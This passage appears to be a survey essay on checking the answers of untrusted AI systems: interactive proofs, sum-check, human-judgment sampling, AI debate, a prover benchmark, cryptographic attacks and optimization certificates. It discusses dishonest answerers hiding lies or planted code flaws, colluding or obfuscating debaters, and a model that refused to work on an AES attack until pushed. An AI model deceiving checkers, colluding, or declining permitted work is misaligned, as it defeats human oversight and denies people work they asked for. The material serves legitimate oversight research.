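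Evidence about checking is harder to interpret. When Christiano asked for examples of security flaws that remain hard to confirm after someone points them out, Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. Christiano suggested studying cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as software that someone can attack, and measuring whether reviewers need one, ten or a hundred hours to find a problem. In one possible experiment, an AI would hide flaws in useful programs, and reviewers would send back whatever they couldn't follow. If reviewers still accepted plenty of programs, and attackers then found few of the hidden flaws in them, Wentworth's argument would be much weaker.

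## The view that questioning the answerer widens what can be checked

Fischer's *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* relies on a third view, that a checker can confirm much more by asking the answerer random questions in an interactive proof than by reading a fixed text, as the optimists and the doubters mostly picture. The additional answers it can confirm include claims that something doesn't exist, such as a faster chip or a shorter route. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985.

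Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrate this view with a taste test. Marla tells Arthur that she can distinguish Coke from Pepsi. She turns her back while he pours one into each of two cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and names them. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so if Marla is right 50 times in a row, Arthur should be convinced, even if he can't taste the difference himself.

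The test works because Marla can't predict where the Coke will be. If a checker's questions were predictable, the answerer could write out the whole conversation beforehand and submit it as an ordinary certificate. Arora and Barak prove that questioning without randomness therefore covers exactly the problems in NP.

### Telling two networks apart

Two networks are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The renaming is a witness for "yes". For "no", nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair. Trying every renaming would settle the matter, but a network of 50 points has more than 10⁶⁴ of them. An interactive proof avoids this:

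1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. It renames the points of that network at random and sends the result to the answerer.
3. The answerer replies with the network it thinks the checker chose.
4. The checker rejects the claim if the reply is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

Suppose the first network is a ring of six points and the second is two separate triangles. Every point has two links in both networks, but renaming the points cannot join the triangles, so the answerer can always tell which network it has received. Now suppose both networks are rings of six points and the answerer falsely claims that they differ. A random renaming of one ring looks exactly like a random renaming of the other, so the message contains no information about the coin, and even a superhuman answerer can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a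 row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

This protocol fails if the answerer can see the coin, for instance through a hardware bug. In another protocol, the checker hides nothing. If neither network has any symmetry, each has n! differently named versions, where n is the number of points. Together, the two networks have n! versions if they are isomorphic and 2 × n! if they are not. The checker publishes a random rule that gives every network a short code, along with a random target code, and the answerer must find a version with that code. The answerer succeeds more often when the networks are not isomorphic, because there are twice as many versions to search, and enough repetitions make the difference in success rate clear.

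Known algorithms decide isomorphism in barely more than polynomial time, so few people would need an untrusted system for this. The example matters mainly because the same approach works for much harder questions.

### How far questioning reaches

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE.

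This covers "no such object exists" because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn, erasing its notes after each one. The search might take 2ⁿ steps, but it never needs much memory, and if it finds nothing, no certificate exists. PSPACE therefore contains both NP and coNP. It also contains questions about who wins many kinds of game under perfect play, and it covers part of Zoellner's request for the best AI chip. Once someone has defined the permitted designs and a practical test of their speed, "no permitted design is faster than this one" has an interactive proof. Fischer would use such proofs to make the answerer return the first valid certificate in dictionary order, so that it has no choice of answer.

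### The sum-check protocol

Shamir's proof depends on a method called sum-check, which can confirm that a logical formula has no solution. It first turns the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "x and y" becomes xy
- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy

The polynomial equals 1 when an assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't, so adding up its values over all assignments counts the solutions. The formula has no solution exactly when the sum is 0.

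Take the formula "(x or y) and not x". Its polynomial is

P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x).

It has one solution, x = 0 and y = 1, but suppose the answerer claims that it has none.

1. The checker asks for P(x, 0) + P(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The true answer is 1 − x², whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1. That would expose the lie, so the answerer sends x − x², whose values add up to 0.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The false polynomial gives −20, while the true one would give −24. The answerer must now defend the claim that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20.
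3. The checker asks for P(5, y) as a polynomial in y. The true answer is −20 + 16y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −24. The answerer sends −20 + 20y, whose values add up to −20 as required.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 3, and works out P(5, 3) for itself. The result is 28, but the answerer's polynomial gives 40, so the checker rejects the claim.

An answerer who lies once must keep lying until the checker can compute a value without help. The lie goes undetected only if the checker picks a random number at which the true and false polynomials agree. In the first round that would have happened at x = 1, where both equal 0. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree in at most d places, so this is rare when the checker has many numbers to pick from. In practice, both sides do the arithmetic modulo a large prime p. With m variables, the chance that a lie goes undetected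 is at most md/p, according to MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026). For 400 variables, degree 5 and a prime near 2⁶¹, this is less than one in 10¹⁵.

### The work left to the answerer

The checker does little work in sum-check, but an honest answerer that follows the protocol directly has to add up the polynomial's values over every assignment. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. Arora and Barak point out that the answerer must in effect count solutions, which seems harder than deciding whether there are any. A system might therefore determine that a formula has no solution and still be unable to prove it this way, although it could sometimes write an ordinary refutation instead. IP = PSPACE guarantees that some answerer could convince the checker, but not that anyone can build one.

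The outlook is better when a program for the task already exists. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used sum-check to design a protocol for circuits of logic gates. The answerer's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. The checker's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the depth of the circuit, which is the number of gates in the longest chain that must run in sequence. A large computation can therefore be checked quickly if most of its steps run in parallel. This helps an asker with a weak computer, but the asker must already have the program, because the protocol only confirms that the answerer ran it correctly.

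Nor does questioning help anyone write a specification, so Zoellner's "harmless" chatbot is still out of reach.

### Proofs that consult human judgment

People can often judge things they can't define. A lawyer can say whether a clause in a contract is acceptable without a formula for acceptability. But if an AI system writes thousands of long contracts, lawyers can't read them all. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether one untrusted system could prove the result of a computation that calls on human judgment at many points, while people make only a few of those judgments themselves.

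Sum-check doesn't carry over directly. The checker in the example had to work out P(5, 3), which is easy with a formula, but nobody can ask a lawyer about a clause that is "5" acceptable. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that no method can handle every computation of this kind. If the result depends on each of 10,000 judgments being right, a checker that examines only some of them may miss the one that is wrong.

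Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust. The result must stay the same if at most a small fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. In their most economical protocol for this case, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. The answerer carries out the computation and records every judgment it uses.
2. It sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from altering the record later.
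3. It proves that it has a record with that fingerprint, and that the record leads to the claimed result.
4. The checker picks entries at random, and people make those judgments for themselves.

If at most a fraction ε of the recorded judgments are false, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. If more are false, a random sample will probably include a false one. With ε at 1%, a sample of 200 judgments misses all the false ones at most 14% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 misses them all less than once in 20,000 times. These figures are the same whether the computation uses 10,000 judgments or 10 million.

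Using the fingerprint requires assuming that the answerer can't break the cryptography behind it. That assumption is harder to rely on when the answerer is superhuman. Chen and colleagues give versions that are sound even against an answerer with unlimited computing power, but these take more rounds and more work from the checker.

They consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. That is reasonable when asking whether most of a report's claims are correct, but less convincing for contracts, where one bad clause out of 1,000 can ruin the whole document. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority view. This protects against occasional human error, but a dishonest answerer can concentrate its lies on a single clause. If three people judge each of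 1,000 clauses, it can hide a bad one by falsifying just two of the 3,000 judgments.

A database can be easier to handle than a person because one can extend it to a low-degree polynomial, while nobody has such an extension for a lawyer's judgment. If the checker can query that polynomial anywhere, Chen and colleagues need only one query and no robustness condition. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) likewise notes that IP = PSPACE still holds when both sides have such an extension.

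Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their protocols on real tasks, and they leave open which tasks are robust. The checker also needs a description of the whole computation, even if it is too weak to carry out the computation itself. They leave for future work the case where people don't know how to do the task at all, which is the usual situation with a superhuman system.

### Debate between two AI systems

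In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as another way to use human judgment. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle. In theory, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, even when the computations consult human judgment.

It can check more because it relies on stronger assumptions. Chen and colleagues note that the two systems must have a reason to argue against each other, they must be equally capable, and one of them must be truthful. If both would benefit from the same wrong answer, they might not expose it. By contrast, a single-answerer proof is sound even if the answerer is entirely dishonest.

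The original theory also assumed that the honest side could simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) reduced this to a polynomial number, but for a more limited class of problems. When debaters have realistic computing power, a dishonest one can easily produce an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument whose flaw an honest opponent has no practical way to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) shows how to avoid this problem for arguments that are stable enough against small errors.

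*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with an example from research. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees that this is true if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. She lists two-thirds of the papers as sound and supportive. If her claim is false, at most half of the papers really are, so at least a quarter of her list is false. If her opponent, Bob, picks one listed paper at random to check, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie.

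If Alice instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could change the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, so an honest Alice has to find one that is less sensitive.

Checking a paper may require a further debate about its claims. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, he reaches a lie about once in 64 debates, so several hundred debates would almost certainly expose one. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if debaters can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. A real opponent may know enough about contracts to go straight to the bad clause, in which case this limit would not apply.

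So a debate between systems with limited computing power also needs a kind of robustness. The main advantage of such a debate over the protocols of Chen and colleagues is that Alice breaks the question into parts as she goes, so nobody has to describe the whole computation in advance. This suits open-ended research better, provided people can find an honest Bob.

### Interactive proofs by current systems

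Whether real systems can do the answerer's part is an experimental question. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, tested ten AI models on Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 cases from 15 families of problems. Each model could write and run code, and had 600 seconds to read the task, find a proof and get it past the checker. A single rejection ended the attempt. The table gives the average number of cases that two OpenAI models passed over three runs:

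| Tier | Task | Cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Submit one certificate for a problem in NP | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| 2 | Complete an interactive proof over several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | Write a proof for an existing tool, such as Lean | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

Shu and colleagues built each case around a hidden structure that makes it solvable. They kept a case only if Sol could finish it in time when given the solution and at least one weaker model failed without that help. The scores therefore don't estimate how often AI can prove things people need. Every claim in the benchmark was also true, so the scores measure how well models prove true claims, not how well they deceive a checker.

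The failures in the second tier are more informative. In the run that Shu and colleagues analysed, Sol failed 16 of the 40 cases and Terra failed 31. Sol had found the right method in eight of its failures, and Terra in seven. Practical errors, such as sending a badly formatted message or losing track of the exchange, occurred in seven of Sol's failures and 18 of Terra's, sometimes alongside a wrong method.

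Shu and colleagues then gave Terra three kinds of advice. Practical tips, such as keeping a record of the checker's messages and leaving time to submit, raised its passes from 9 to 14. A general description of the right method left them at 9. Terra chose a suitable approach more often with this description, but the cases where it had the right approach and still failed rose from 7 to 13. Advice on how the particular case was built and how to tackle it raised passes to 22. Terra's main difficulty was turning a general method into a complete proof for a particular case.

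Tools mattered even more. On 18 cases from the first tier, Sol passed 12 with tools and 2 without, and Terra passed 10 with tools and 2 without. An answerer confined to a sealed computer should therefore still be able to write and run programs.

Outside a benchmark, a checker could also allow more than one attempt. If an honest answerer makes a mistake, the checker can start again with new random questions. Each attempt also gives a liar another chance, but the added risk is small. Merlin-Bench's version of the network test asks 24 questions, so even after 1,000 attempts a liar's chance of success would be less than 1 in 16,000.

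## Searches whose answer can be tested once it is found

Some questions ask for an object that people can examine once they have it. In *The NP genie*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence. Once people know where to look, the evidence must settle the question for every competent person who examines it, so nobody has to trust the genie. Its answers are limited to 1,000 characters of plain English.

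The table lists some of the things that Aaronson would ask for, roughly from the firmest check to the weakest.

| Request | What people could check | What might stay in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sketch of a solution to P versus NP | The full proof that experts write from it | Very little |
| The identity of bitcoin's anonymous creator | A message that only the creator's secret key could unlock | Whether someone else got hold of the key |
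| The wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 | Serial numbers on the parts | Why it crashed |
| An experiment that reveals new physics | The result, once other laboratories repeat it | Which theory explains it |
| Intact dinosaur DNA | The DNA in the fossil | Whether it came from something more recent |
| The Ark of the Covenant | The age and materials of the remains | Whether they are the Ark |

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the last example because a witness has to be easy to verify, and it is unclear how anyone who dug up the Ark could tell that it was the Ark. An aircraft's maker keeps records of its parts, but people have only the Bible's description of the Ark, which a good copy would fit equally well. The description might also be wrong. Aaronson mentions speculation that the Ark held statues of pagan gods instead of the Ten Commandments, in which case people who relied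 on the Bible might reject the real one.

Another commenter, Lou Scheffer, guessed that the genie would save mathematics and science only about 50 years, because checking a discovery takes much of the technology needed to make it. In 1900 the genie could have described the structure of DNA, but confirming it required X-ray crystallography, which began in 1912. Scheffer thought the genie would be most useful where the search is huge and the check is low-tech. For example, people could find ancient records with only a shovel if the genie told them where to dig.

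### Factors and old ciphers

Factoring fits Scheffer's description well. RSA is an encryption system in which each public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. To measure how hard the primes are to find, researchers try to factor published challenge numbers. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored one with 260 digits, or 862 bits. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since February 2020. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, gives the larger prime in full, so anyone can divide the challenge number by it and confirm there is no remainder. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number.

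Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to graphics processors, and nobody had to review the agents' code before accepting the results.

The challenge numbers protect no one's messages, so their factors matter mainly as evidence about the security of keys that people do use. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, says an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, which an attacker could find by trying 2⁷⁴ possibilities. Weis said that many organizations with large stocks of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys. The factors alone do not certify that claim, because it also depends on an estimate of how fast the work grows with key size.

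Historical ciphers also fit this category well. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) reported that the engineer Carter Church had used an OpenAI model to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. These solutions are valuable mainly to historians.

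To check a proposed cipher key, someone applies it and sees whether the result makes sense. This test is more reliable for long texts than for short ones. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and many of them turn a very short message into readable text. Once the message reaches about 30 letters, usually only one does. Codes in which each number stands for a whole word are harder to check. A number that occurs only once could stand for any word that fits, so a solver might get a general's name wrong even when the rest of the letter reads perfectly.

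### Attacks that run and attacks that don't

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let anyone confirm who signed a message. Its designers wanted it to be secure even against quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's models, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a better attack on HAWK. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

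The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), calls this kind of cryptographic attack extremely easy to verify. Anyone can run the code and see that it recovers keys and signs messages. The attack takes a few hours on a weakened version of the HAWK signature scheme that the designers supplied as a challenge.

One recovered key might not be enough to show that an attack method works, because the attacker could have learned that key in some other way. A careful checker therefore picks a new key at random and keeps it secret, much as the checker in an interactive proof hides its coin toss. Anthropic tested an attack on a weakened version of another cipher this way.

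A successful attack on a small version of HAWK doesn't show how weak the larger versions are. Those remain impractical to attack, so the claim that they are weaker than promised depends on mathematical analysis. HAWK's designers accepted the claim and withdrew their proposal the day after Anthropic published it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK can still be secure, but only in a form too inefficient to compete with other schemes.

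The attack was valuable because it came before anyone depended on HAWK. AI's share of the credit is less clear. Daan van Gent, who had been working on an attack himself, thinks only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, points out that a person reached similar results later that week.

The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. This result cost about as much as the one on HAWK, but nobody can run the attack, because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts the attacker chooses, so the only evidence is an argument on paper. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green is still unsure how much of the speed-up is real. He warns that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones, so human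 attention has become the bottleneck. A formal proof could help, but experts would still have to check the statement being proved.

### Why security is harder to certify than an attack

Running a successful attack on a security system proves that the system can be broken. The claim that a system is secure is much harder to support, because it covers every possible attack, including those that nobody has thought of.

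A proof that RSA is secure would have to show that no fast method of factoring exists. That would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving some well-known problem, but they can only conjecture that the problem is hard.

Cryptographers therefore rely largely on failed attacks as evidence that a system is secure. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from systems withstanding rigorous scrutiny, and that people should welcome AI as a new source of that scrutiny. Such confidence can be misplaced. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and other researchers had already come close to breaking it three or four times. Green thinks that too few people have studied even the older problems, including RSA, for anyone to be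 certain that no good attacks remain.

An untrusted answerer's failure to find an attack is weaker evidence still, because the answerer may be withholding one or may not have tried hard enough. Aaronson notes that with an honest genie, silence would mean that there is no evidence to find. Anthropic's model, which nobody suspects of hiding anything, said that it was impossible to improve on the known attacks on AES when first asked, and would not engage with the problem. It found the improvement only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new.

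People can safely use an untrusted system to find out that a cipher is broken, but not to establish that it is secure.

### More flaws than people can fix

A software flaw is also easy to confirm if the report includes an input that triggers it. But the maintainers must then work out how serious the flaw is, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it.

AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In a critical review, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, or about 4%, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The ledger may not yet show every repair, but the gap is large enough to suggest that another thousand reports would do little for security until someone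 deals with the existing ones.

Nor would clearing the backlog show that no flaws are left, although a machine-checked proof can sometimes rule out a whole class of them.

### Certificates that are dangerous to publish

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

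The public can't check any of this. Anyone who believes it is relying on the word of two rival labs and two governments, though it would be surprising if all of them were wrong. Only a week earlier, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) had given a reason to suspect that the labs weren't withholding encryption breakthroughs. The best outside evidence comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery "new" and "valid". But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of it through classified channels, and that he would not say which algorithms it affected.

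Organizations have responded differently. The US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The two labs had planned to move several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. The British agency kept its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Without the details, an outsider can't tell which response fits the danger.

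If an attack is practical to run, its discoverers can prove that they have it by recovering a key that an outsider made up, without explaining how the attack works. This test doesn't work for an attack like the one on AES, which takes too much computation to run. The certificate for such an attack is the method itself, and publishing it could help attackers.

A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes avoid this, because it convinces a checker that someone has a certificate without revealing it. Google tried one in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two programs with which a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind bitcoin. They estimated that the computer would need almost 20 times fewer qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, than earlier work had suggested. They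 kept the programs secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company then exploited bugs in Google's proof software to "prove" the impossible claim that it had a program that used none of a basic type of logical operation. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but until the fix its proof had given outsiders much less assurance than it seemed to.

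Bischoff adds in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google's method did not stay secret for long. Even an announcement without details can help competitors, because they learn there is something to find. The same could happen with the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. The labs point out that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, so secrecy may only provide time to replace the weak algorithms.

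### Designs that need a laboratory

Davis suggested asking Aaronson's genie for blueprints of a practical fusion reactor, and another commenter wanted to know which compounds would treat a given disease. To confirm these answers, someone would have to build the reactor or make the drug.

Protein design is an easier case because each test is small. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that laboratory tests had found evidence that proteins based on its model's designs bound to five targets. About 11% of the designs worked. That may be enough when tests are cheap. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about nine times in ten.

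These designs are a borderline case of what a witness can certify, because laboratory measurements can be wrong and a protein that binds to its target may still be useless or harmful as a medicine. Testing also carries a risk that checking a factorization does not, because the laboratory has to make the protein to find out what it does. If the designer is untrusted, people must first judge whether the protein is safe to make.

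## Optimization problems and dual certificates

An optimization problem asks for the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery route or the most profitable production schedule. A checker can confirm that a proposed plan obeys the constraints and calculate its cost or profit, but that doesn't rule out a better plan. The missing evidence is a dual bound, a proven limit on how good any plan can be, and a plan that reaches this limit is optimal. Someone who claims to have the best plan must therefore certify both that the plan achieves its stated value and that no plan can do better. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) divides claims about the smallest XOR circuits in the same way.

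### Adding up constraints

Suppose a workshop makes x batches of one product and y batches of another, and earns $3,000 and $2,000 per batch. In thousands of dollars, it wants to maximize 3x + 2y subject to

- x + y ≤ 4 (labour)
- x + 3y ≤ 6 (material)
- x ≤ 3 (demand for the first product)
- x, y ≥ 0

This is a linear program, because the earnings and the constraints only add up multiples of the variables, and fractions of a batch count as valid. The plan x = 3, y = 1 meets every constraint and earns 11. To prove that no plan earns more, double the first constraint and add the third:

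2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every valid plan satisfies both constraints, so it also satisfies this combination. The certificate is the list of multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each of the first three constraints.

Other multipliers can give weaker bounds. Tripling the first constraint gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and since y can't be negative, 3x + 2y is at most 12. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out a plan that earns 11.5.

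The general argument takes one line. Let c list the earnings per unit, A the coefficients in the constraints, and b the limits. A plan p ≥ 0 is valid if Ap ≤ b. Now take any multipliers u ≥ 0 for which the combined constraint has coefficients at least as large as the earnings, so that uA ≥ c. Then

c·p ≤ (uA)·p = u·(Ap) ≤ u·b.

Any such u proves that no plan earns more than u·b, a fact called weak duality. Finding the u that gives the lowest bound is another linear program, called the dual. By strong duality, if the original problem has a best plan, the lowest bound equals what that plan earns. So every solvable linear program has a certificate of optimality with one number per constraint.

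The same method can show that no valid plan exists. Take the constraints x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ 1.5 and y ≥ 1. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 2.5, which contradicts the first. By Farkas's lemma, whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some combination of them gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5. The multipliers used in that combination are a refutation that anyone can check by arithmetic.

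### Flows and cuts

Many practical problems involve moving as much as possible through a network. In this example, water flows from a reservoir to a town through two pumping stations, A and B:

| Pipe | Capacity | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reservoir to A | 5 | 3 |
| Reservoir to B | 2 | 2 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 |
| A to town | 2 | 2 |
| B to town | 4 | 3 |

The town receives 5 units. It can't receive more, because all the water has to cross a line that separates the reservoir and A from B and the town, and the three pipes that cross this line (reservoir to B, A to B, and A to town) have a total capacity of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Doubling the capacity of the pipe from the reservoir to A would therefore not get any more water to the town.

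A cut divides a network's points into two sides, with the source on one side and the destination on the other. The max-flow/min-cut theorem of Ford and Fulkerson guarantees that the largest flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, so a flow and a cut of equal value together certify the answer. Trabelsi (2026), in *Rounded Potentials Certify Exact Maximum Flow*, observes that these two parts can differ greatly in size. The cut takes one bit per point, to record which side it is on, while the flow takes one number per pipe, and a dense network has far more pipes than points.

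Trabelsi shows that one short number per point, which works like a height, is enough for both. The checker calculates the flow in each pipe from its capacity and the difference in height between its ends, then tests whether about as much water leaves each point as enters it. Rounding the heights causes small errors, but they add up to less than one unit across any cut. If all capacities are whole numbers, the largest flow is too, so these errors can't change it. This certifies how much the network can carry, but setting the valves still requires an exact flow.

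### Plans in whole numbers

Often a plan must use whole numbers. A hospital can't perform a fraction of a transplant, and a power plant is either on or off. Such integer problems are usually much harder to solve and to certify than those that allow fractions, because a combination of the constraints may no longer give a tight bound.

If 2x ≤ 3, the linear bound on x is 1.5. When x must be a whole number, it is at most 1, and no multipliers applied to 2x ≤ 3 alone can prove that. A further rule can: if an expression is always a whole number, the checker may round its limit down. Suppose three jobs each clash with the other two, and a manager wants to schedule as many as possible. Let a, b and c be 1 for the jobs chosen and 0 for the others. Then

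a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1.

Setting a, b and c to one half satisfies these constraints and gives a total of 1.5. Adding the constraints gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, so the total is at most 1.5. Since the number of scheduled jobs must be whole, the manager can schedule only one.

Branching proves the same thing by cases. If the manager leaves out the first job, the second constraint allows only one of the other two. If the manager includes the first job, neither of the others can be included, because both clash with it. Either way, the total is at most 1. Most solvers for integer problems use a method like this called branch and bound, which splits the problem on one variable at a time and abandons a case once its dual bound shows that it can't beat the best plan found so far.

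A proof of optimality has to cover every case, and each split can double the number of cases, so thirty splits in a row can produce more than a billion. Good rounding steps often avoid most of these cases, but if NP and coNP differ, no proof system gives every integer problem a short certificate.

In *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026) certified Chvátal's conjecture for sets drawn from eight elements. The conjecture states that if a collection contains every subset of each of its members, no family of sets in it that all overlap in pairs is larger than the largest family in it whose members all share one element. With eight elements, there are 2²⁵⁶ families to rule out. An earlier researcher had solved this case without a certificate and estimated that one would take up more than a terabyte, too much for the checker.

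Looney and colleagues instead divided the problem into 38 parts and certified each. The certificates totaled 14 gigabytes, and checking them took 1,970 seconds of computing time. Writing them roughly doubled the computation needed to solve the problem. Part of the saving comes from not certifying the division into parts, which rests on a proof that people have to read.

### Certifying that a plan is nearly the best

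People can often do without a proof of optimality. Suppose a delivery schedule costs $102,000 and a dual bound shows that no schedule costs less than $100,000. The schedule then costs at most 2% more than the best one. The answerer can tighten this guarantee by finding a cheaper schedule or a higher bound, and can submit the best schedule and bound it has when time runs out. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) reports that commercial solvers also stop by default while a small gap remains between the solution and the bound, of between 0.01% and 0.0001%.

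Such bounds can also come from other kinds of argument. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, certify the cheapest series of actions that reaches a goal, for example in planning a robot's movements. One checker confirms that the plan works and finds its cost, say 10. For the bound, the answerer describes a set of pairs, each made up of a situation and a cost at which the robot might reach it. It then proves three things:

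1. The set contains the starting situation at cost 0.
2. No action leads out of the set while the cost stays below 10.
3. The set contains no situation that meets the goal at a cost below 10.

No series of actions can then reach the goal for less than 10. The set may include situations the robot can never reach, which often makes it much simpler to describe than the true set.

### Errors in existing solvers

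Certificates are useful partly because ordinary solvers can make mistakes. Most store numbers to limited precision and accept a plan that comes close enough to meeting the constraints. Hoen and Gleixner checked how often this leads to a wrong decision in SCIP, a widely used open-source solver, running a basic form of branch and bound. Every decision was correct on 55 of 57 problems that are easy for such solvers, but on only about half of 50 problems chosen to be numerically difficult.

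Most of the faulty runs contained only a few wrong decisions, but a few can make the final answer wrong. On one problem, SCIP reported a lowest cost of about 11,209 when the true figure was about 113,091, because it had accepted a plan that slightly broke the constraints. On another, it reported that there was no solution, although one exists.

Weak duality makes many rounding errors easy to repair. Suppose a solver reports the workshop's multipliers as 1.9999 and 1 instead of 2 and 1. Combining the constraints then gives

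2.9999x + 1.9999y ≤ 10.9996.

This falls short of 3x + 2y by 0.0001x + 0.0001y. The constraints imply that x is at most 3 and y at most 2, so the shortfall is at most 0.0005, and the workshop can't earn more than 11.0001. This bound is slightly weaker but completely reliable. Hoen and Gleixner could confirm at least 93% of SCIP's decisions in each set of problems with fast methods of this kind.

SCIP has since gained a mode that uses exact arithmetic, described in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025). It can also write a certificate in a format called VIPR, which allows three kinds of step: combining constraints, rounding, and splitting into cases. The scheduling example uses these same steps. A separate program checks the certificate.

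The exact mode is about ten times slower than the default. In tests with two hours per run, it solved 161 runs to optimality, while the default solved 342. SCIP also simplifies a problem before solving it, and VIPR can't express those steps, so the certificate proves a bound only for the simplified problem. If a bug in the simplification removed the best plans, the certificate could pass the check even though the bound was wrong for the original problem. A separate method can certify the simplification for some problems in which every decision is yes or no.

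### Proof logging and its cost

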